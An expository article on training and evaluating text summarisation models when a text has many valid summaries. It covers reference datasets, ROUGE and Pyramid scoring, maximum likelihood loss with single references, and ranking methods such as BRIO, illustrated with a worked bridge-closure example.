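# Summarisation with many valid outputs: training on preferences and training on a single reference

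## What is a summary, and how is a model trained to write one?

A summary is a short text that can be read in place of a longer one. Getting computers to write summaries, called automatic summarisation, is a long-standing problem in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers now mostly use neural networks, which they train on texts paired with summaries written by a person or sometimes a stronger model. Each of these summaries is called a reference summary. Most datasets have only one per text, according to *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of reference affects the scores that summaries get.

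A text usually has many good summaries, which differ in wording, in the facts they keep and in the reader they suit, so one reference per text is usually not enough. A model can learn to imitate the single reference, or it can learn from people's judgments about which of several summaries is better, and it learns quite different things from each.

The quality of a summary is a matter of judgment. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labellers, people paid to compare or rate summaries, and described a good summary as a shorter text that "has the essence of the original". They listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, giving more weight to those earlier in the list, and warned that no fixed rule settled the trade-offs. For most purposes, a looser minimum standard is enough, in which a valid summary is faithful to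 the text, short enough, and useful to its intended reader.

An invented example shows how much room that leaves. Take this local news item:

> Hill Road bridge closes on 3 March for eight weeks of repairs; buses 12 and 14 divert via Mill Lane; shopkeepers fear losing trade.

And take four candidate summaries, meaning summaries of the same text that somebody could compare:

- **A:** "Hill Road bridge closes for eight weeks from 3 March for repairs"
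- **B:** "From 3 March, buses 12 and 14 go via Mill Lane because the Hill Road bridge is shut"
- **C:** "Shopkeepers fear lost trade when Hill Road bridge shuts for eight weeks"
- **D:** "Hill Road bridge closes for eight months from 3 March for repairs"

Summary A suits a driver, B a bus passenger, and C someone interested in how the high street is doing. All three are valid. D is false because it changes "weeks" in A to "months". Suppose that human writers, asked to summarise the item, produce A 50 per cent of the time, B 25 per cent, C 15 per cent and D, by mistake, 10 per cent. Real writers would produce hundreds of other versions, but four are enough for the arithmetic.

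### Copying and rewriting

An extractive summary consists of passages lifted from the text. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) defines an abstractive summary as a compressed paraphrase that may use words not in the text. For the bridge item, an extractive program could return the first clause, and A is close to that. B departs further from the item by joining the closure and the diversion with "because", where the item lists them side by side.

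Extraction is safer than rewriting. A copied sentence can mislead out of context, but rewriting can also change the facts, for example by turning weeks into months. One of Nallapati and colleagues' models was given a story about a chemical in broccoli that kills the bacteria behind most stomach cancers. Its summary was "broccoli sprouts contain deadly bacteria", which takes four of its five words from the story.

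The same paper contrasts summarisation with machine translation. A translator has to keep everything, and nearly every word of the original has a counterpart in the translation, whereas a summariser has to leave out most of the text. Two competent people can disagree about what to leave out, so some of the variation among summaries is in content rather than style.

### A probability for a whole summary

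A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To get the probability of a whole sequence, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. For a summary $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, written from a text $x$, this gives

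$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a model produces the four summaries in the bridge example exactly as often as the human writers do, and each word is one token. A and D both open with "Hill", so that word has a probability of 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 at the first step. "From", which opens B, has 0.25, and "Shopkeepers", which opens C, has 0.15. After "Hill", the next five words are certain because A and D share them. The next word is then "weeks" (in A) with a probability of 5/6 or "months" (in D) with a probability of 1/6, and every word after that is certain. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.60 × 5/6 = 0.50 for A and 0.60 × 1/6 = 0.10 for D, which match the human writers' frequencies.

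The true summary and the false one therefore differ at only one of the twelve steps. A real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so any particular summary has a tiny probability, but the calculation is the same.

Researchers call the summarising model a policy when they view it as a probability distribution over summaries. To write a summary, the program picks a token, appends it, and repeats until it picks an end marker. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, a hundred runs on the bridge item will yield about fifty copies of A, twenty-five of B, fifteen of C and ten of D. If it always picks the most likely next token, it writes "Hill", later "weeks", and so returns A every time. Stiennon and colleagues always picked the most likely token in their final evaluations, after finding that more random sampling gave worse summaries. How varied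 a model's summaries are therefore depends on both the sampling method and what the model has learned.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and preferences

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large, general body of text. Stiennon and colleagues' models were pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. A pretrained model can already summarise a text to some extent if the prompt first shows it several other texts with good summaries.

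Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model on pairs of texts and reference summaries, and raises the probability the model gives each reference. If the dataset pairs the bridge item with summary A, SFT raises the probability of A, token by token.

In preference-based training, a labeller reads two candidate summaries of the same text and records which is better. Training then makes the model more likely to write summaries of the preferred kind. According to Lambert, SFT gives the model a specific response to learn, while preference training works on whole responses and shows the model what a better one looks like and what to avoid.

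Training on reference summaries and training on preferences are normally two stages of one process. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on reference summaries, then started preference training from that model. So an experiment comparing the two methods usually compares a model fine-tuned only on references with one trained on references and then on preferences.

### Where the reference summaries come from

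These experiments repeatedly use three datasets. Researchers built each one by finding short texts on the web that looked like summaries and pairing them with the longer texts they accompanied, rather than by commissioning summaries.

**CNN/DailyMail** comes from two news sites that publish bullet-point highlights with their stories. An earlier team had turned the bullets into fill-in-the-blank questions for testing reading comprehension. Nallapati and colleagues restored the bullets to their original order and treated each story's set as one summary of several sentences.

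The highlights have faults as summaries, so a reference summary is not necessarily a valid one. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to use a seven-point scale to rate the highlights against the crudest extractive method, copying the first three sentences of the article. The copied sentences averaged 6.23 and the highlights 5.54. The copied texts were 50% longer, which helped their score, but after adjusting for length they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68. In a sample of 143 judgments, the highlights lost by three points or more in 20. In 13 of those 20, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writer had assumed that the reader could see the headline. In 10, they contained information that was not in the article.

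**XSum** is harder for a model. BBC articles open with a one-sentence introduction written by a professional, typically the article's author. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) uses that sentence as the reference and the rest of the article as the text to summarise. In one example, the article places an accident on a beach at Caparica, south-west of Lisbon, and the reference has only "a beach in Portugal", which is correct but which copying alone would not produce. About 36 per cent of the words in XSum references do not occur in the article, compared with 17 per cent for both CNN and the Daily Mail. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) found 39 and 17 per cent in a much smaller sample of 50 articles from each dataset.

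The journalist wrote XSum's reference sentence to open the article, not to summarise the rest, so the remaining text may not repeat every fact in it. XSum's articles also all come from one outlet and follow one format. XSum and CNN/DailyMail are still standard test datasets, and *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) uses both in its experiments.

**Reddit TL;DR** is named after "too long; didn't read", the tag that users of the forum site Reddit put on a short version of their own post. The original collection holds about three million posts. Stiennon and colleagues cut it to 123,169, keeping posts from forums that a general reader could follow. They also kept only posts with reference summaries of between 24 and 48 tokens, so that length would have less effect on people's judgments. About two thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships. Below,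 "Reddit TL;DR" means the filtered version.

Here the summary is written by the person who wrote the post, who knows more than the post contains and usually wants something from the reader, most often advice. One poster, nervous about a first date at the beach, wrote "a bit scared" in the post but "terrified" in the summary. The poster knows better than anyone how scared they were, but a labeller who checks the summary against the post could fairly mark it down for exaggeration.

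| Dataset | Pairs | Length of text | Length of reference | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 311,672 | 766 words on average | 53 words on average, in three or four sentences | Nallapati and colleagues |
| XSum | 226,711 | 431 words on average | 23 words on average, in one sentence | Narayan and colleagues |
| Reddit TL;DR | 123,169 | at most 512 tokens | 24 to 48 tokens | Stiennon and colleagues |

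### Scoring by shared words

Human ratings cost money, so researchers have long wanted an automatic score. They usually use ROUGE, a family of measures from Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) that count the overlap between a candidate summary and one or more references. The simplest, ROUGE-1, is the share of the words in the reference that also appear in the candidate. Word order does not matter, and a word that occurs twice in the reference counts twice only if it also occurs twice in the candidate.

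That original version measures only recall, so a candidate can score higher simply because it is longer. Researchers now commonly report an F1 score, which balances recall against precision, the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference. ROUGE is still common, appearing in 79 per cent of the recent summarisation papers surveyed for *References Matter*.

Papers usually report ROUGE scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and good systems score well below 100. Narayan and colleagues found that copying an article's opening sentences gets a ROUGE-1 of about 41 on the Daily Mail, 29 on CNN and 16 on XSum. They also tested a program that chose the best sentences by looking at the reference, which no real system can do, and it scored 55, 50 and 30. So on XSum, even choosing the best sentence leaves most of the reference unmatched.

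Suppose A is the only reference for the bridge item. It has twelve words, counting "for" twice. D, the one false summary, contains eleven of them and scores 0.92. B and C are both true, but each shares only six words with A and scores 0.50. The words B shares are "Hill", "Road", "bridge", "from", "3" and "March". The F1 version lowers B to 0.40 for its extra words and leaves the scores of C and D unchanged.

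Lin noted that a text may have several good summaries, and when a dataset supplies several references, he scores a candidate by its best match among them. With A, B and C all as references, B and C would each score 1. D would still score 0.92, because a count of shared words treats "months" as one missed word in twelve and cannot reflect its importance.

More references would fix the treatment of B and C, but the common datasets do not have these extra references. A model trained on the bridge item will probably have only A as its reference, though a quarter of the writers would have written B. What should a model learn when A, B and C are all acceptable?

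## How much do good summaries of the same text differ?

Two summaries can give the same facts in different words. "Repair work will shut the bridge on Hill Road for eight weeks starting 3 March" gives the same facts as summary A of the bridge item but contains only eight of A's twelve words. Summaries can also differ in content. A gives the length of the closure and the reason for it, while B leaves out both and covers the buses. Emphasis varies too. C opens with the shopkeepers, but another writer could have opened with the closure and put the shopkeepers last. Summaries also vary in length, which is hard to separate from content because a writer with ten words has to drop facts that a writer with fifty can keep.

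None of these differences alone makes a summary invalid. A summary can leave out a fact if the omission does not mislead and the rest is still useful to the intended reader, though readers' needs vary. "Shopkeepers fear losing trade" is faithful and short, but someone who has not seen the news item cannot tell why the shopkeepers are worried. D is invalid because it is false, however close its wording is to A's.

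People's summaries of the same text may differ because the text has many good summaries, or because some of the writers did a poor job. To tell which, researchers need to check the summaries' quality as well as measure how much they differ.

### How little people's summaries overlap

Some early summarising programs picked the sentences that contained a text's most frequent words. Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, compared such programs with people choosing representative sentences from the same articles. The programs' choices hardly differed from one another, while the people's varied far more, though less than random picks would have. The people's choices also had little in common with the programs'. Since everyone chose from the same sentences, these differences were in content, not wording.

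Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, found low agreement between people and between one person's choices on different occasions. Resnick concluded that an article probably has no single representative set of sentences and may have many equally representative ones. Differences in taste between people cannot explain why one person chooses differently the second time, but carelessness could, and the low agreement alone does not rule it out.

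Later studies let people write in their own words. In 2001 the US standards agency NIST began running the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a yearly test of summarising systems. *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (Harman and Over, 2004) measured how much the human contributions to the test varied in the first three rounds. For the 2001 round, ten retired information analysts assembled sets of about ten documents and summarised each set at several lengths. Two other people then independently summarised each of the thirty test sets.

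Harman and Over compared the two extra summaries in twenty of those sets. For each pair, they divided the number of distinct words found in both summaries by the number found in either. The average was 0.15 for 50-word summaries and 0.20 for 200-word ones, even though they counted common words such as "the". Only six of the twenty pairs of 50-word summaries had any three-word sequence in common. A and B share 6 of their 23 distinct words, so they score 0.26 on this measure.

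The most similar pair of 50-word summaries was about the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Both covered the spill, the clean-up and the consequences for Exxon, but one mentioned five criminal charges and the other a cost of almost $2 billion. They also gave conflicting figures for the oil spilled, 8.4 and 11.3 million gallons. The least similar pair was about crashes of US military aircraft. One writer wrote generally about how often crashes happen and how the press covers them, while the other listed the aircraft lost, year by year.

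To test how much the choice of human summary affects a system's score, NIST had one judge score the same system-written summaries against each of two human ones. The judge decided how much of each clause in the human summary the system's summary expressed, then averaged the results into a coverage score. The two coverage scores differed by an average of 48 per cent of the higher score for 50-word summaries and 43 per cent for 200-word ones. The word overlap between the two human summaries barely predicted the size of the difference. Harman and Over suspected that the judge could recognise the same content in different wording, so the gap came from differences in content.

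Some of the gap must come from the judging. Lin reports in *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (2004) that judges in the 2001 single-document task agreed with their own earlier ratings only about 82 per cent of the time. In 2002 Harman and Over kept the human summary fixed and changed the judge. Across six document sets, the highest and lowest of three judges' scores for a 50-word summary differed by 48 per cent on average. Changing the judge therefore mattered about as much as changing the human summary had the year before.

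For one task in 2003, NIST tried to make the summaries more alike by giving all the writers the same question to answer from the documents. This did not help much, and four people's 100-word summaries still had an average word overlap of only 0.20.

### Which facts everyone includes

For *Examining the consensus between human summaries* (2003), Van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries, each of about 100 words, of one BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. They then broke the summaries into small statements, for example that the police had arrested a suspect, or that the suspect was Dutch.

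The 50 summaries contained 256 different statements, and each summary had between 32 and 55 of them. Only three statements appeared in all 50, and together they amount to "Fortuyn was murdered". To fill a 100-word consensus summary, van Halteren and Teufel had to include every statement that at least 30 per cent of the writers had used. They looked for groups of writers who shared a point of view but found no clear ones.

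Not all of this variety was legitimate, because 87 of the 256 statements were not in the BBC report. Some of those were true and the writers knew them from elsewhere, while others were false, such as the claim that police arrested the suspect at the scene. Most of the writers were students working in a second language, so professionals might have made fewer mistakes. The report did support the other 169 statements, which is at least three times as many as any one summary contained.

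A single human summary is a poor guide to what a good summary must include. *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire* (Nenkova, 2005) gives an example from DUC 2001, where two people summarised the same articles about hurricanes. One listed major storms with their years and locations. The other described where hurricanes form, how rainfall in Africa affects them, and why the potential damage is growing. Across the whole task, the list-writer's coverage scores were significantly lower. Nenkova attributes this to the writer's unusual approach, and the list does read as less useful to most people. But coverage measures overlap with one other person's summary, so a good but unusual summary would also score badly.

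### The Pyramid method

Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, deal with this by comparing a summary with several human summaries at once and giving more credit for facts that more people included. The method has five steps:

1. Several people summarise the same text or set of texts independently.
2. An annotator goes through their summaries and marks each piece of information, up to the length of a clause. Each piece is a content unit, and different phrasings of the same information count as one unit.
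3. Each unit gets a weight equal to the number of human summaries that contain it.
4. The annotator finds the units in the summary under test and adds up their weights. Information that no human summary contains has a weight of zero.
5. Dividing this total by the highest total possible with the same number of units gives the score, which runs from 0 to 1.

In one of Nenkova and colleagues' examples, six people summarised articles about an industrial espionage case. All six included the fact that an executive named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, with wording as different as "the hiring of Jose Ignacio Lopez" and "moved to VW overnight". That unit therefore has a weight of 6. Three people gave the date, March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3. Usually a few units have high weights and many have a weight of 1, which is why the method is called the pyramid method.

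Suppose four people summarise a text, and their summaries contain four units with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A new summary contains two of these, the ones with weights of 4 and 2. The best possible pair would have been 4 and 3, so the score is

$$\frac{4+2}{4+3} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86.$$

Several different summaries can get full marks. If two units share the top weight and four share the next highest, a four-unit summary needs both of the top units and any two of the other four, which gives six equally good choices. The method therefore allows for summaries that differ in content as well as wording.

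In the bridge example, A, B and C serve as the human summaries. The closure appears in all three, so it has a weight of 3. The start date and the eight-week duration each appear in two. The repairs, the buses and the shopkeepers each appear in one. A contains the closure, the date, the duration and the repairs, and scores 8/8. B and C each score 6/7. D has the same units as A, except that its "eight months" matches nothing in the human summaries and counts as zero, so D scores 6/8.

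This looks like the right order, but B and C have an advantage because they helped to set the weights. If the pyramid excludes the summary being scored, as in Nenkova and colleagues' experiments, B and C each score 3/5. D scores higher on the same pyramids, with 4/6 when B is excluded and 5/6 when C is excluded. A false statement lowers the score no more than a true one that no other summary includes. The method measures how well a summary selects its content, so someone has to check separately whether the content is true.

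A very short summary can also score 1 by containing only the most popular fact. A modified score corrects for this by dividing by the highest total possible for a summary with as many units as the average human summary.

Nenkova and colleagues recommend building each pyramid from four or five human summaries. They collected ten 100-word summaries for each of three sets of articles, then scored summaries against pyramids built from between one and nine of the others, treating the result with nine as correct. They counted scores within 0.06 of each other as equal, because two annotators scoring the same summary differ by about that much. With one human summary in the pyramid, they misjudged how two summaries compared 35 per cent of the time, and one summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8 depending on which human summary they used. With four, the error rate fell to 14 per cent,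 and they never ranked the worse summary above the better one. With five, the error rate was 10 per cent.

Van Halteren and Teufel had estimated that 30 to 40 reference summaries were necessary. Nenkova and colleagues point out that the two estimates were made for different purposes. Van Halteren and Teufel wanted the whole ranking to stay nearly the same, so it mattered even if two summaries of almost equal quality swapped places. The Pyramid method treats such summaries as tied. Five reference summaries seem to be enough to decide whether one summary is clearly better than another, though that figure comes from only three sets of articles.

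### The same differences under ROUGE

A person has to annotate the content units, which took Van Halteren and Teufel about half an hour for each 100-word summary. They also ranked their 50 summaries by shared words, which a computer can count instantly, instead of by shared statements. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.45, and one summary went from 42nd place to 4th.

The bridge example shows how that can happen. The F1 version of ROUGE-1 is

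$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words shared}}{\text{words in candidate} + \text{words in reference}}.$$

Against A, this again gives 0.92 for D, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for B. The rewording of A at the start of this section has all of A's facts but scores 0.59, well below D, the false summary.

Using B or C as the reference changes the scores a good deal:

| Candidate | Reference A | Reference B | Reference C |
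|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| D (false) | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

With B as the reference, D scores the same as A and higher than C. With C as the reference, D scores lower than A but well above B. The false summary never scores lowest, whichever true summary is the reference.

*References Matter* tested how human summaries score against each other, using three datasets with several references per text. SummEval has 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with the original highlights and ten more summaries from crowdworkers. GUMSum has 48 documents from 12 genres, with five summaries each. DUC2004 has 489 news articles, most with four summaries of at most 75 characters each.

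The study scored each human summary against the others for the same text using ROUGE-L, which counts the words in the longest series that two summaries share in the same order, allowing gaps. A and B share six words, but A has "Hill Road bridge" before "from 3 March" and B has it after, so only three words count and the score falls from 0.40 to 0.20. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the human summaries averaged 28.5 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC2004.

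Three master's students rated the GUMSum summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the text, fluency and relevance, and the human-written ones averaged between 4.2 and 4.7 on each. These same human-written summaries had a ROUGE-L of about 27 against each other. High ratings combined with low overlap are better evidence that a text can have several good summaries than low overlap alone.

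Scores also varied widely among summaries of the same text. On SummEval, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of an article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average. For machine-written summaries, the gap was less than 20 points. The comparison is rough because the study scored the two groups against slightly different sets of references.

### Does averaging over many texts help?

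In *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, Lin accepts that documents can have "multiple, very different, equally valid summaries", but argues that a single reference for each text can still give stable results if there are enough texts. Researchers usually average a system's ROUGE scores over hundreds or thousands of articles, so a reference that happens to lower the score on one article may be offset by a reference that raises it on another.

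His evidence is that extra references made little difference to the correlation between systems' average ROUGE scores and the average coverage scores that human judges gave them. For 100-word summaries of single documents in DUC 2002, the correlation for ROUGE-1 was 0.98 with either one or two references. In DUC 2001, it was 0.76 with one and 0.80 with three.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The judges were also measuring how much of one human summary each system covered, so their agreement with the metric partly reflects a shared focus on resemblance to a reference. In addition, two of the thirteen systems in 2002 scored far below the rest. Nenkova lists coverage scores of 0.06 and 0.08 for those two, and between 0.29 and 0.39 for the others. Two outliers like that can push a correlation close to 1 even if the order of the other eleven is largely luck.

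Harman and Over offer more direct support because they swapped the human summaries. In 2001, the coverage scores of twelve systems under one set of human summaries correlated at 0.64 with their scores under another. In 2003, when both the summaries and the judges changed, the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.90. Harman and Over concluded that averaging over dozens of document sets keeps the ranking fairly steady, but warned against relying on the scores for any individual set.

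*References Matter* ran the same kind of test on ROUGE. The study picked one human reference at random for each text, ranked the systems by their average scores, and repeated this 100 times. It then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A tau of 0.5 means about three quarters of the pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings.

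The test included three scores that look beyond exact word matches. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context, and BLEURT is a language model fine-tuned on human ratings. The average agreement between rankings was as follows:

| Score | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
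| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On DUC2004, averaging works as Lin would expect, and the choice of reference hardly affects the ROUGE rankings. But on SummEval, even after averaging over 100 articles, a different choice of references reverses the order of about a quarter of the pairs under ROUGE-1, and some of the rankings are almost unrelated to each other.

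*References Matter* suggests that DUC2004 is stable because its summaries are so short. DUC2004 also has by far the most texts, which would favour Lin's argument. Another likely reason is that its four systems were further apart, and a large gap is easier to detect with any score. With all the references in use, the systems' ROUGE-1 scores covered about 10 points on DUC2004, from 37 to 48, but less than 4 points on GUMSum. BERTScore's poor result on GUMSum fits this explanation, since it put all four systems within a quarter of a point of each other. The three datasets differ in too many ways to say how much each factor matters.

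So averaging over many texts can make a single reference good enough to compare systems that clearly differ in quality. It is much less reliable for choosing between two good systems, which is usually what researchers want to do.

Scores based on meaning are steadier on SummEval, and BLEURT is steady on all three datasets. But a steady score can still be wrong. On GUMSum, where recent language models wrote the summaries, all the scores correlated weakly at best with human ratings of individual summaries.

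Using more references generally made the rankings more stable. On SummEval, when ROUGE counted only the best match among several references, it needed five to ten of them to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging over the references worked better, and with more than three, ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore. More references also brought the scores closer to human ratings on SummEval, but not on GUMSum.

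## What does training towards a single reference teach a model?

A single reference is an unreliable basis for scoring summaries, but a model usually has only one per text to learn from. How much this matters depends on which summaries of a single text get a low training loss, and on what happens when the model has to fit thousands of texts at once.

### The loss on one summary

Supervised fine-tuning normally uses maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model's parameters to make the references in the dataset as probable as possible. For a text $x$ with reference $y^*$, the quantity to minimise is the loss

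$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}) = -\log P(y^* \mid x).$$

The loss is zero if the model gives every token of the reference a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero. Researchers also write the loss at each step as a cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit a target distribution $q_t$ over the vocabulary:

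$$L_t = -\sum_{v} q_t(v) \log P(v \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}), \qquad q_t(v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v = y^*_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This target is called one-hot, because the reference token gets 1 and every other token gets 0.

Suppose a model produces the four bridge summaries as often as the human writers do, and the dataset pairs the item with summary A. The model gives "Hill" a probability of 0.60, which adds 0.51 to the loss (using natural logarithms), and later gives "weeks" a probability of 5/6, which adds 0.18. It gives each of the other ten words a probability of 1, which adds nothing, so the total loss is 0.69.

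A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, show that one training step raises the reference token's logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. At the first word of the bridge summary, "Hill" goes up by 0.40, "From" goes down by 0.25 and "Shopkeepers" goes down by 0.15, all multiplied by the learning rate. The loss treats "From" and "Shopkeepers" like any other wrong answer, even though each begins a good summary.

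### Does one reference rule out every other summary?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *BRIO* that maximum likelihood assumes a one-point target, in which the reference summary has all the probability. A model with zero loss would give every other summary a probability of zero. For the bridge item, it would give A a probability of 100 per cent and B and C zero, the same as D.

This is true of a model that reaches zero loss. But a model has one set of parameters for all texts, and to reach zero on all of them it would have to predict exactly which summary each writer happened to produce. Imagine a thousand notices of bridge closures, each from a different town and each with one reference. If their writers behave like those in the example, about 500 references will resemble A, 250 will resemble B, 150 will resemble C, and 100 will contain a mistake like D's. Nothing in a notice indicates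 which kind of summary its writer chose. The average loss is then

$$-\sum_{y} p(y) \log P(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of writers who produce summary $y$. It is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the writers' shares.

| Model | A | B | C | D (false) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the writers | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 1.21 |
| Nearly always writes A | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.32 |
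| Rarely makes the mistake | 55% | 27.5% | 16.5% | 1% | 1.35 |

A model trained on one reference per text can still learn to write varied summaries. If it always wrote one kind of summary, its loss would be infinite as soon as the training data included a reference of another kind, because it would have given that reference zero probability.

The argument assumes that the model generalises across similar texts. A large model trained many times over on a small dataset can instead memorise each reference, and so approach the one-point target on the texts it has seen. Li and colleagues similarly consider the loss less of a problem in pretraining, where the data are vast, than in fine-tuning, where the examples are few and cover less.

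In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) compared how much models and people vary their outputs on four tasks: translation, text simplification, story writing and dialogue. Every input in their data had at least five human-written outputs. They sampled repeatedly from a model on the same input and measured how much the samples differed in words, grammar and meaning, then did the same for the human outputs. Models rarely see several references for one input in training, so if training towards a single reference determined how much they vary, they should have varied far less than people on every task. The models varied less than people in translation and simplification, but more in stories and dialogue. The study did not include summarisation, which constrains a writer more than a story does but, unlike translation, lets the writer choose what to include.

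The loss also trains the model to reproduce the writers' mistakes. In the table, a model that rarely produces the false summary, D, has a higher loss than one that produces it as often as the writers do. Maximum likelihood therefore trains the model to write D 10 per cent of the time, for the same reason that it trains the model to write B 25 per cent of the time.

### What the loss leaves out

Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons why maximising likelihood differs from producing good summaries. One is that the loss does not weigh errors by their importance. Suppose the reference contains the words "closes" and "weeks". If a model gives "weeks" a probability of 5/6 and "months" 1/6, its loss at that step is 0.18. If another model is certain of "weeks" but gives "closes" 5/6 and "shuts" 1/6, its loss at "closes" is also 0.18, although "months" would mislead a driver and "shuts" would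 not.

Weak references are another problem, since the model has to give probability to all of them. In CNN/DailyMail, for example, some references end with an invitation to "click here" for a match report or more news, which is useless in a summary. Liu and colleagues found the phrase in 331 of the 11,490 references in the test set, but in only 103 of the articles. The pretrained model BART, which they had fine-tuned on this dataset, wrote it in 96 of its summaries.

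The Reddit references have less obvious faults. Labellers gave only 23 per cent of them the top overall score of seven out of seven. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters on these references, and its summaries got that score 20 per cent of the time. Copying the references more exactly would therefore have brought little further improvement.

The model also never trains on its own partial outputs. In training, it predicts each token from the reference's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from tokens it generated itself. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Suppose the model starts a summary with "From 3 March, shopkeepers". None of the four bridge summaries begins that way, so training on them gave the model no practice in continuing from there, and one odd choice can lead to another.

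A model that matched the writers perfectly would not have exposure bias, since it would only produce beginnings that writers also produce. Real models don't match them perfectly, and a longer summary gives them more chances to drift from what writers would produce. Liu and colleagues compared models' confidence in the tokens they generated with how often those tokens were correct, meaning that they matched the reference. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's average confidence was 0.74 and its accuracy was 0.37. On XSum, where a summary is one sentence, a similar model called PEGASUS had a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.47. They think the gap is smaller on XSum because short summaries leave less room for exposure bias. That is plausible, but the comparison involves two different models. Part of the apparent overconfidence also comes from having one reference, because a valid word that the reference's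 writer did not use counts as an error.

### Softer targets and more references

The simplest repair is label smoothing, which moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target away from the reference token and divides it equally among all the others:

$$q_t(v) = \begin{cases} 1 - \varepsilon & \text{if } v = y^*_t \\ \varepsilon / (N-1) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 50,000 tokens, each alternative gets 0.000002. This discourages extreme confidence, but it does not favour valid alternatives over nonsense. At the start of the bridge summary, "From" gets the same tiny share as "broccoli".

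Collecting several references for each text gives the training target real information about alternatives. For the bridge item, summaries from twenty writers would give "Hill" a share of roughly 0.60, "From" 0.25 and "Shopkeepers" 0.15, so the model would not have to infer these shares from other towns' notices.

Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested the idea on a smaller problem, predicting the next word of a passage. They used 55 English passages, cut off at 2,687 points, with about 40 people's guesses at each point. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct on either the word that actually came next in the passage, the most common human guess, or all the guesses in proportion to their frequency.

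They then measured the total variation distance between the models' guesses and people's. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no word in common. A model that always opened the bridge summary with "Hill" would be at a distance of 0.40 from the human writers.

| Training | GPT-2 | Mistral |
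|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The passage's actual next word | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common human guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All the human guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| One group of people against another | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on the single actual word hardly changed either model. A couple of thousand examples are too few for a model to learn much about variety from one answer each, so this result does not refute the argument about the thousand notices. It does show that training on many answers per example can work with little data. In a further test on GPT-2, 16 guesses at each point were enough for a large improvement.

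The most common guess alone gave much of the benefit, and nearly all of it for GPT-2. That guess is a better single target than whatever one author happened to write. Keeping the less common guesses clearly improved Mistral further, but its answers to factual questions with one correct answer got worse. Groot and colleagues also warn that moving from single words to whole texts may be difficult. Using this method for summaries would also mean paying people to write dozens for each text, and if a tenth of them write "months", the model will learn to write it too.

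### Ranking candidates with BRIO

A summarisation model usually has to choose among possible summaries, so it should give better ones a higher probability. Liu and colleagues tested whether BART did this by generating several candidate summaries of each CNN/DailyMail article and comparing the ones with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores. The best candidates averaged 54 on ROUGE-1 and the worst 33, but BART gave the better one a higher probability only 54.8 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Maximum likelihood training raises the probability of the reference, but its objective does not depend on how the model ranks the other summaries.

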